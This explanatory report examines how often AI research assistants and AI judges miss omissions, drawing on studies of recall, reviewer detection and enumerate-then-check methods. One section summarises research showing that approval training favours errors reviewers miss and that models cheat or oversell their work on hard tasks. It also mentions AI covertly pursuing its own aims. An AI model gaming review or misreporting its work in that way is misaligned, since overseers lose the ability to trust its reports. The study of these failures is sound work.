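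These experiments show that training for supported claims can remove true ones, but not that it removes the disputed, important or hard-to-cite ones first. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had a list of what each answer should have contained, and the Meta team explains that accuracy measures are popular partly because nobody has a reliable way to find all the relevant facts. To test directly which claims are lost, researchers could compile such lists beforehand, train otherwise identical models with and without a citation reward, and compare what each left out.

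Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, faced the same difficulty with invented citations. Asking for sources increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in models that had been through the later stages of training than in models that had not. An evaluator that looked only at surface features of citations also scored the trained models' output higher, because it contained more of those features. Naboulsi still answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because instruction-following could explain the results and he did not vary the reward during training. The claim that citation checks cause omissions needs the same kind of proof.

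One way to change the incentive is to reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that scores answers against a checklist of facts compiled before training. Leaving out a fact on the checklist then lowers a model's score, but leaving out a fact that the compilers missed still does not.

### The errors that reviewers don't catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader argument about which errors survive review. They consider plans to hand alignment research to AI systems. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is covertly pursuing its own aims. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

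Training on human approval discourages errors that reviewers notice. It doesn't discourage errors they miss, and it encourages missed errors that make the work look better. Suppose a system makes 20 errors per report and reviewers can detect only ten of them. If training removes nine of those ten, reviewers see a 90% drop in errors, but each report still contains 11, ten of which they can't detect.

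Bowkis and colleagues don't single out omissions, but their argument implies that omissions would make up a growing share of the remaining errors, because a reviewer who only checks claims can't detect a missing one. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens. Bowkis and colleagues give evidence that current models cheat or oversell their work on hard tasks, but accept that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

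They also argue that correct findings can add up to an overconfident assessment. For example, ten papers might each support the conclusion that a new AI system is safe, and each might have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Even then, a reviewer could check every paper and find that the uncertainty stated in each is correct.

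The report on the manufacturer could mislead in the same way. Its findings on the full order book, the healthy margins and the affordable loan might each cite a different document, but all three depend on the largest customer staying, so the letter affects them all. Checking them separately would suggest that the buyer had three independent reasons for confidence.

A reviewer with too many papers could ask an AI system to pick out the most important. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer then has to trust the system's judgement of importance. They suggest a test for a related approach, in which an AI system condenses a body of research into a few new papers. A second system reads only those papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it predicts badly, the condensed version has left out something that mattered. The test measures coverage, but someone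 must have the original conclusions to compare with the predictions.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), an essay that Bowkis and colleagues draw on, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about evaluating this work. Much alignment research is experimental, and he thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science because doubtful interpretations usually lead to testable predictions. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as analysing threats or planning an overall strategy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

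He adds that the AI systems need only match the best human researchers at first, so their work should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. He also expects a lot of effort to go into the problem, because companies that want AI to do biology or product design also need to evaluate work that has no simple score.

Carlsmith accepts that combining varied evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual work, but he doubts that the early stages need more of it than people can manage. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that judgement enters before the evidence is combined, because even an apparently routine safety test requires somebody to decide which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. They also doubt that later research will correct mistakes in time, because people might not discover that an assessment was too optimistic until after they have deployed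 a dangerous system.

Carlsmith's case seems stronger for false findings than for omissions. Another team that repeats a published experiment may get a different answer if the result was wrong, but it has nothing to repeat if a report left the result out or nobody ran the relevant test. The hexamethonium researchers did get real-world feedback, but not until a volunteer fell ill.

His distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it is more useful here. A citation check evaluates an output. To evaluate the process, an overseer can test an AI system on tasks where people can judge the results well, and estimate how far its performance is likely to carry over to tasks where they can't. The firm buying the manufacturer could run its assistant on the documents from an earlier purchase, which its lawyers had read in full, and count how many of the lawyers' findings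 it missed. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task whose results they can't evaluate. The firm would still have to judge whether the new seller's documents were similar enough for the earlier count to apply.

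## How much do AI research assistants leave out?

Counting an assistant's omissions requires a list of what it should have found. A firm that tests its assistant on an earlier purchase has such a list, because its lawyers read every document. Researchers similarly give an assistant a question that people have already answered thoroughly, and check its answer against the existing one. Nobody can measure recall on a new question, which is often the kind people want an assistant for.

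Many of these lists come from medicine. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance where to search and which studies will qualify, then publish a list of the studies they included. A meta-analysis also combines the results of those studies into a single estimate.

The reference lists used to score assistants are also incomplete. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 422 meta-analyses in the Nature group's journals. Annotators selected meta-analyses whose full list of included studies they could read, and copied out 15,921 entries. On average, the team could match only 51.6% of a meta-analysis's entries to PubMed by title. A system earns marks only for finding the matched studies, so the score covers about half of what the original reviewers used. Reviewers also overlook eligible studies, and an assistant that finds one of these gets no credit and a lower precision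 score.

### Twenty medical questions

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, took their reference lists from 20 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews of medical treatments. They chose reviews from mid-2026, after the tested chatbots' training data ended. The chatbots could not have memorised these reviews, but they may have been trained on earlier versions.

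The team put each question to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which could search the web. The prompt's first sentence presented the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher who compiles evidence, and the rest stayed almost the same. The team ran each combination four times, which produced 720 answers. An AI tool proposed matches between the cited studies and Cochrane's lists, and one of the researchers checked every match by hand.

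On average, an answer contained 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane had included.

| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Share of cited studies on Cochrane's list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% |

Gemini's citations included the highest share of studies on Cochrane's list, but Gemini also had by far the lowest recall. Liu and colleagues think the number of studies cited largely explains the differences in recall between chatbots. Only about 3% of the citations that the team could trace to a real study had an error in a detail such as the author or year. Another 23, all from Claude, led to no real publication. A reader who looked up the cited studies would have found few errors, even though the average answer left out three-fifths of the studies on Cochrane's list.

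The user's stated role made a smaller difference. Recall was 42.8% for researchers, 38.6% for clinicians and 36.1% for patients, who may be the least able to notice omissions.

Some of these omissions are excusable. The chatbots were told to "find individual primary studies" but were not asked for all of them, and four good trials might be enough for a patient. They were also told not to use existing reviews, a restriction an ordinary user would not add. Without it, a chatbot could have taken the list of studies from a good review. About a quarter of the cited studies were on neither Cochrane's list of included studies nor its list of excluded ones. The team did not judge whether these were mistakes or eligible studies that had appeared since Cochrane's search.

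The results are still better than those of several earlier tests. Liu and colleagues cite one test in which the best of six systems found five of 14 studies, and another in which one chatbot found one of 24 trials and a second chatbot found two.

The findings above concern ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues left deep research modes to future work, but two small studies have tested them. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (2025), a manual PubMed search on dental implants found 124 articles, 23 of them relevant. ChatGPT's deep research mode found 114 and selected 13, but two of those were irrelevant or nonexistent, so its recall was 11 out of 23, or 47.8%. ChatGPT took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

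The other study, *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026), included a preliminary search for existing reviews. Human reviewers found eight relevant reviews in PubMed. Every GPT-5 mode tested, including Deep Research, found two of them. Deep Research produced the most structured summaries, so better structure did not indicate a more complete search. Each study covered only one topic, so they can't show whether deep research modes generally find more than ordinary chat does.

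### Where the missing studies went

A recall figure doesn't show how an assistant came to miss items. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, recorded enough detail to work this out for Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant that searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 126 million papers. They gave it the questions behind four recent reviews. For each question, Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, scored them against criteria that the researchers adjusted to match the original review's, and kept those above a threshold.

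| Review | Studies in the original review | Not retrieved by Elicit | Retrieved but rejected | Kept by Elicit | Eligible studies that only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 31 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Cost-effectiveness of promoting physical activity | 50 | 27 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 48 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

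Elicit missed 125 of the original reviews' 195 studies. Fifteen were not in Semantic Scholar, so no query could have found them. Another 76 were in Semantic Scholar, but Elicit did not rank them among its 500 results. It retrieved the remaining 34 and then rejected them, often because it could not determine whether they met a criterion such as the age of the participants. It rejected one study on breast reconstruction that met every criterion, because the study scored 4.8 and the threshold was a score above 4.8.

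Three of the four ways to lose a document occurred here. Lau and Golder did not test the fourth, in which an assistant reads a document but does not report it. The largest group of lost papers, 76 of the 125, were in the index, but finding them would have required a different search. A careful review of Elicit's rejections could have recovered another 34, because Elicit shows its verdict on each criterion in a spreadsheet. A larger index would have recovered at most the remaining 15.

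The last column of the table shows that the original authors had missed studies too. They confirmed that 11 of the studies Elicit found met their criteria. None of the four that Elicit added to the fertility review was in MEDLINE or Embase, the two large medical indexes that reviewers usually search. The study it added on physical activity was in a database the original team had searched, but their filter for economic research had removed it.

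Counting these 11 studies raises Elicit's combined recall from 70 out of 195 (36%) to 81 out of 206 (39%). It also lowers the recall of the original searches, to an average of 94.5% according to Lau and Golder. Even that is probably too high, because the count excludes any study that both the original team and Elicit missed.

Lau and Golder's precision figures, 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the traditional searches, aren't fairly comparable, because they measured the traditional searches before anyone had screened the results and Elicit after it had done its own screening. Before screening, about 115 of Elicit's 2,000 results were eligible, which is just under 6%. The searches date from early 2025, and Elicit has probably changed since then.

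*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that carries out a whole meta-analysis. The researchers used it to study whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people, and compared the result with a published meta-analysis of seven studies. The system included five of the seven, a recall of 71.4%. Its search missed one of the other two, and it could not process the second because the full text wasn't readily available for automatic download.

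The team also gives a "corrected" recall of six out of seven, or 85.7%, presumably by excusing the study whose text was unavailable. That is a reasonable way to judge the system's decisions, but the reader would still get a report based on only five of the seven studies. The system also included three studies that the published analysis did not. One appeared after the search for that analysis ended, another was on a site its authors hadn't searched, and the third was irrelevant.

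The two analyses measure the average effect in standard deviations. The published estimate was 0.020, almost no difference, while the system's was 0.143, a small advantage for the language models. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard these as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work. But under that tolerance, any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would have counted as agreement, including a modest advantage for either human writers or AI. A reader who wanted to know whether AI messages are more persuasive would have drawn different conclusions from the two reports.

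The missing studies are only one possible reason for the difference. The extra studies also affected the estimate, and the two analyses sometimes took different figures from the same study.

### Questions with a definite list of answers

Gupta and colleagues use questions with definite answers, which avoids much of the argument over what belongs in a reference list. They classify each response as fully correct, fully incorrect, partly correct (with some answers missing), or complete but with wrong answers added.

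In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent was fully correct on 66.1% of questions and listed every correct answer plus extra ones on another 10.3%. It therefore left out at least one correct answer on about 24% of questions, and GPT-5 Pro did so on about 27%. Their F1 scores (81.9 and 79.0) were much higher than their shares of fully correct answers because an incomplete list still earns credit under F1.

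Some failures had mundane causes. For a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that was supposed to hold all the data, could not open it, and stopped. The Gemini agent also found the data, but went on to other sources and got the answer partly right. The opposite failure is padding a list with doubtful answers, which Gupta and colleagues call hedging. For instance, a system asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra or Sydney".

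F1 scoring makes some hedging worthwhile. Suppose an assistant has submitted s answers, c of them correct, and the reference list contains g. F1 works out as 2c/(s + g). Adding an answer that has probability p of being correct changes the expected score to

2(c + p)/(s + g + 1)

This is an improvement whenever p is more than half the current F1. An assistant that has found eight of ten answers, with no mistakes, has an F1 of about 0.89 and will raise it on average by adding any answer with a better than 44% chance of being right. The 70% chance that a judge would accept the customer's letter was too low to raise a score based on average support, but it would be more than enough to raise F1 on average. A developer who wants fewer omissions therefore has a reason to prefer F1, though it will lead to some wrong answers.

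Repeated attempts also help. The share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 85.7% with eight. If the higher figure means that at least one of the eight attempts was right, a user would still need a way to tell which.

Scores have risen quickly since January, although the latest ones are hard to compare. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) shows the Gemini agent still first on the leaderboard at Kaggle, the site that ran the original evaluation, with 81.9 on 23 April. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, later listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931. A similar site, LLM Reference, gives an F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3 in July, but the figure comes from the model's developer, Moonshot, which has not disclosed how it ran the test. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, ran its own comparison. Its best result on 14 August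 was 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 25 search turns. OpenRouter calls this "benchmark accuracy", which may be a stricter measure than F1.

An average F1 of 0.95 means average recall could be anywhere from about 90% to 100%. So if the developers' figures are right, the best assistants now miss few answers to questions of this type. These figures are not a good guide to omissions in literature reviews or due-diligence reports, because each question in the benchmark states exactly what qualifies.

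### Surveys and reports for work

Recall is much lower when the assistant also has to decide what matters. *Can Deep Research Agents Find and Organize?* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaxoBench, a test based on 72 highly cited surveys of computer science research. Each survey sorts papers into a tree of topics, and the trees contain 3,815 papers in total. Seven deep research agents received only a survey's topic and had to find and organise the papers.

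OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had the highest recall at 20.9%. Gemini followed at 15.2% and Grok at 12.8%, and the other four scored between 3.2% and 6.6%. These are older agents, and the reference lists reflect one group of authors' judgement of which papers to include. Another group of experts would not have chosen exactly the same papers, though surely more than a fifth would have overlapped.

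The agents matched the experts' headings much more closely than their selection of papers. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the topics matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. o3 scored 0.83, and ByteDance's agent, Doubao, scored 0.81 despite finding only 3.2% of the experts' papers. A reader who compared only the tables of contents would have had little reason to suspect that o3's survey contained nearly seven times as many of those papers as Doubao's.

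Good citations are not a reliable sign of good coverage either. Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* scores systems that write research summaries separately on coverage and citation quality. In results from 2025, OpenAI's deep research product scored 0.228 for covering the expected references and 0.399 for citation precision. A simpler search system running on Claude Opus 4 had much higher citation precision (0.701) but lower coverage (0.173).

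*DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI research assistants on professional research. On a sample of 24 cases, o3 Deep Research scored 52.2% for coverage, ahead of deep research products from Perplexity (47.1%) and Qwen (38.4%). All three did worse on breadth than on depth. The results suggest that the search procedure matters as well as the model. An open-source research program scored 11.7 points higher than the benchmark's own program when both ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it also did better than o3 Deep Research.

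*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current agents on 203 tasks from everyday life and work. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria for a good report, about 20 per task, and weighted them by importance. An AI judge then marked each criterion as met or not. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%, and no agent reached 70% in any of the seven subject areas.

Omissions account for only part of the remaining 36.6%. A report can also fail a criterion by giving a wrong figure, citing the wrong kind of source or using the wrong format. The judge also made mistakes, and in a trial it agreed with human markers on about 84% of criteria. But the team did identify omission of specific requirements as a common failure.

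The part of these tests closest to due diligence is LifeSearch's research on companies and their competitors, but its agents search the open web. The firm buying the manufacturer has 5,000 private documents, many of which may make sense only alongside others. A score for web research doesn't show how many of those documents an assistant would overlook.

### Which omissions bias the conclusion?

An assistant that misses half the studies may still reach the right conclusion if the half it finds is typical. Suppose it misses a share m of the relevant studies. The studies it finds show an average effect of F, and those it misses an average of M. The average over all the studies is (1 − m)F + mM, so the assistant's figure is off by

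F − [(1 − m)F + mM] = m(F − M)

If the omissions are random, F and M differ only by chance, and the errors tend to cancel out over many questions. But omissions can also be systematic, meaning that the assistant is more likely to miss some kinds of study than others. F and M may then differ in the same direction every time. For example, an assistant might find six trials with an average benefit of 6 points and miss four with an average benefit of 1 point. It would then report a benefit of 6 points, when the average of all ten trials is 4.

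In the experiment with the 20 Cochrane reviews, the chatbots often returned a somewhat different list when Liu and colleagues repeated a prompt. To measure the overlap between two answers, they divided the number of Cochrane studies that both included by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. Some omissions were therefore due to chance, and asking again would have recovered them.

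Other omissions were much more persistent. All the answers together contained 328 of the 442 Cochrane studies (74.2%), so 114 never appeared. Each study had 36 chances to appear, since three chatbots each answered its question 12 times. If every answer had independently had a 39.2% chance of including a given study, the probability of missing it all 36 times would have been 0.608³⁶, or about one in 60 million. Something about the missing studies or the questions must have made them hard to find.

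Size was the clearest factor in whether a study was found. The studies that never appeared had a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the rest, and each doubling in size raised the odds of being found by 50%. The missing studies were also older (median year 2009, compared with 2014) and less often cited. But when the team analysed these characteristics together, only size had a statistically clear effect, and citations fell just short. That analysis left out 112 studies because their records were incomplete, and these may well include some of the most obscure.

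There is therefore fairly good evidence that chatbots favour large trials, and weaker evidence that they neglect old or little-cited ones. This evidence doesn't show why. Search engines may rank famous trials higher, or the chatbots may treat a large sample as a sign of quality.

Leaving out small trials doesn't always make a conclusion worse. Small trials often report larger effects than big ones, partly because small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so an average without them could be closer to the truth. A meta-analysis also gives them less weight. Omitting small or old studies is more dangerous when they are the only ones that report something, such as a rare side effect. The 1955 paper on hexamethonium was that kind of study, and a preference for large, prominent trials would have made it more likely to be left out.

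Human searches have systematic gaps too. None of the studies that Elicit added to the fertility review were in the two main medical indexes, so repeating the search there would not have found them.

The search itself can also introduce bias, whatever kinds of study are available. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that an early document supporting one side can lead an agent to run similar queries, open more documents on that side, and stop before it finds the opposing evidence. They tested the effect of result order on 200 medical questions, each with a fixed collection averaging about 16 studies. Two fairly small language models searched each collection for four rounds, with the studies supporting a claim listed first in one version and the opposing studies listed first in another.

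The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. Reversing the order of the search results changed the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24, though the collections were identical. More capable agents that read more documents might be less affected. But on an evenly balanced question, a shift of that size could change which side a report supports, even with every citation correct in both versions. Running the same search again would not help if the search engine listed the studies in the same order.

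## Do human and AI reviewers notice omissions?

A missing study, unlike a wrong statement, does not appear in a report for a reviewer to question. Researchers can still test whether reviewers notice omissions by deliberately removing something from a report and seeing who objects. They then know exactly what is missing, which nobody knows for a real report.

### Missing branches and missing arguments

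In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged on each branch. Other participants did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the named branches, so that a faulty ignition, for example, belonged under "all other problems".

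People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39.0% to the three branches missing from the shorter diagram. People who saw the shorter diagram should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0%. When the other three branches were missing instead, people attributed 22.7% to "all other problems" when they should have attributed 61.1%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Most drivers have heard of the missing causes, and the branch for everything else was a cue to think of them.

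In *The Illusion of Information Adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans to imagine a school whose water supply was running low and to decide whether it should merge with another school. Some participants read arguments on both sides. The rest read about half as much, mostly on one side. They were about as likely as those who read both sides to think they had enough information, and felt about as competent to decide. Their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read, yet they expected most other people to agree with them.

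Neither team asked people to look for gaps, so these experiments are better evidence about ordinary readers than about reviewers who suspect an omission. A buyer reading the 40-claim report on the manufacturer is probably in much the same position as Gehlbach's participants, since nothing in the report suggests that there is more to know.

### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a much easier task than checking a report for omissions. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The two versions and the instructions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A short program could do the task perfectly by comparing the versions line by line.

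None of the 14 models came close to that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, had the highest average F1, at 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

To test whether deletions were the problem, the team gave three of the models documents with lines inserted at the same rate. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. With deletions, their scores on the poems were 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would look odd in an old poem even to someone who had never seen the original.

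Fu and colleagues think the explanation may lie in how these models process text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token by comparing it with other tokens in the input and drawing most heavily on those that match best, a step called attention. A deleted line leaves nothing in the edited copy for attention to match. The team tested this by inserting the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something.

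| Model | Average F1 without markers | Average F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where the omission is, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. Reviewers can't use markers on a real report, because they would have to find the omissions first to know where to put them.

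Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a long missing passage once it has started, but scattered single gaps keep interrupting it. A good report with one serious omission may therefore be harder to check than a poor one with many. Reasoning raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash by an average of only 7.9%, and the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens each time, possibly because they were copying out the document to compare it.

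These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. An assistant that can run code could solve the task by writing the short program. Fu and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because they tested only deletions of exact text and gave the models the complete version for comparison.

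### Planted errors in answer keys

Chen and colleagues tested models without showing them the complete version. They had already proved that a reviewer cannot certify completeness without searching everything, and they wanted to measure how often reviewers notice a particular omission. They gave the models answer keys that were supposed to list every word with a certain meaning, according to WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms. They left some keys unchanged, added two wrong words to others, and removed two correct words from the rest, with 240 items of each kind. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

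| Qwen2.5 model | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unsupported additions per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words about six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. This wasn't because they rarely added words, since they added about one to every key that was already complete. The largest model's ratio was only 2.3, but mainly because it proposed far more words. Some of its 5.46 unsupported additions may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms.

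The team then tested GPT-5.1 on the same task and on a second task with no such doubt. The second task reused the 15-word lists and exact rules from the team's listing experiment, and added a key that was supposed to contain every word that fitted the rule. A reviewer only had to go through the list to find an omission.

In that task, GPT-5.1 restored 63.6% of the missing words and caught 94.3% of the wrong ones, but it also added words to 54.4% of the complete keys and removed words from 64.0% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and a difference of 9 points is small enough to be chance. With synonyms, GPT-5.1 restored only 56.9% of the missing words and added something to 84.2% of the complete keys, which gives −27 points.

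An addition from this reviewer was therefore poor evidence that a key was incomplete. The subtraction may still be too harsh, because GPT-5.1 got credit for a missing word only if it named that word, whereas any addition to a complete key seems to have counted as a false alarm. It named more than half of the missing words. A reviewer that suggests too much may be useful if somebody can check each suggestion quickly, but it would do harm in a system that accepted its edits automatically.

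Chen and colleagues also examined 43,227 scored items from a working system that used AI-written answer keys. Omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the keys by about ten to one. The system included an adversarial review stage, and wrong inclusions fell from one round to the next while omissions persisted. This is what one would expect from their proof, but AI judges identified the errors, and nobody ran the system without the review stage for comparison.

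### Missing facts in clinical notes

Some doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A second language model, called a judge, often checks the draft against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the scribes' errors, and tests whether judges can detect omissions.

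The team needed notes with a known omission, but notes written by clinicians were a poor starting point. When the team had AI models compare 98 of them with their transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in one of the two collections. No person confirmed these findings, so the true number of discrepancies may be lower.

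The team instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and used the list to repair the note. They then made a copy of each repaired note with a single error, which produced 500 pairs. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered.

Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in it or because the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared more than once.

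Fox and colleagues tested eight simple designs for a judge. Some judges had to check only that the transcript supported the note, and others also had to check that nothing important was missing. They answered either yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10, and the team asked them either once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

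A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered material, but between 0.50 and 0.63, often close to guessing, when it lacked a fact.

This measure is generous, because someone checking a real note has no perfect copy to score beside it. Judging notes one at a time, the best-scoring design flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges who answered yes or no and had to consider completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the complete notes, so asking them to look for omissions mostly made them flag more notes overall.

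Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with one of the same prompts, flagging 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete ones. Its paired discrimination was still much lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered material (0.96). This gap therefore occurs in more than one company's models, but how often a judge catches an omission depends on the model.

### Physicians and the same two kinds of error

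Fox and colleagues report that physicians, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, when they reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) had planted errors in the messages for their study, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*.

Fox and colleagues suggest that poor detection of omissions in particular may be characteristic of AI judges. But the physicians had no source document in which to check doubtful statements or look for missing ones. They may have caught errors and omissions at equal rates because they were unusually bad at catching errors, not because they were good at noticing omissions. Giving people and AI judges the same transcripts and notes would help to separate these explanations, but Fox and colleagues did not include human reviewers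 in their experiment.

Human reviewers' detection rates ranged from about 25% to 92% in the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected. The tasks varied in difficulty, and only some reviewers could consult the source, so no single figure represents people in general. But if physicians miss at least two-thirds of planted omissions in short messages on familiar subjects, it would be optimistic to expect a buyer to do better with a long report on an unfamiliar company.

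### Listing the facts before checking the report

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing definite to check. Fox and colleagues replaced that question with many smaller ones, each about one fact. Their method has four steps and is a form of enumerate-then-check, which means listing what the source contains and then checking the report for each item.

1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. Because it hasn't seen the note, it can't be influenced by what the note leaves out.
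2. Another step compares the list with the transcript, drops unsupported or duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The system then looks again at the facts it marked as absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

For example, the list might include a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The judge then only has to check whether the note records that allergy.

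On a set of notes that the team had held back, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions. Flagging notes that contained a low share of the facts caught only 7.6%, with the same number of false alarms. One missing fact out of 38 lowers that share by less than three percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so no threshold separated them well.

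The second method came from an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions and kept the versions that scored better. The best-scoring instructions were to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. They barely worked until the team gave the judge room to reason before answering, because it had nowhere to write the list. A single prompt could then do the whole job. The team ran it three times on each note and used the majority answer.

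| Judge | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step system | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions than the four-step system at about a tenth of the price ($0.046 a note, against $0.45), but it gave only a score, so a person would have to reread the whole transcript to find out what was missing. The four-step system identified the missing fact but was poor at spotting invented material, because adding an invented symptom doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Anyone using it would need a separate check for false statements.

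Suppose that half of all notes have an omission. If the four-step system flags a note, the probability that the note has one is

0.246 / (0.246 + 0.027) ≈ 0.90

If it doesn't, the probability is

0.754 / (0.754 + 0.973) ≈ 0.44

A flag is strong evidence of an omission, but the absence of a flag lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%, or to about 40% with the single prompt. An overseer should act on such a system's flags but treat the absence of a flag as weak evidence that nothing is missing.

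### How much of the gain is extra thinking?

The four-step system makes many calls to a model, so it might do better only because it uses more computation. Fox and colleagues tested this on their held-out notes. A simple judge scored 0.570 on omissions without reasoning and 0.670 with extensive reasoning. When they gave the same judge the four-step system's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it scored 0.634 without reasoning and 0.699 with it. A two-step version of the system that listed the facts and judged each one scored 0.786 without reasoning.

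Reasoning and the list both helped, but separate verdicts seem to have helped the most. A judge that has to give one score for a whole note can overlook a missing allergy when the rest of the note is right. Reasoning added 0.123 with the optimiser's prompt but only 0.013 with a carefully written prompt that had eight worked examples, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

The advantage of enumerate-then-check was smaller with Gemini. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the four-step rule flagged 22.1% of notes with an omission, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary judge. As models improve, the method may matter less for detection, but it would still name the missing fact.

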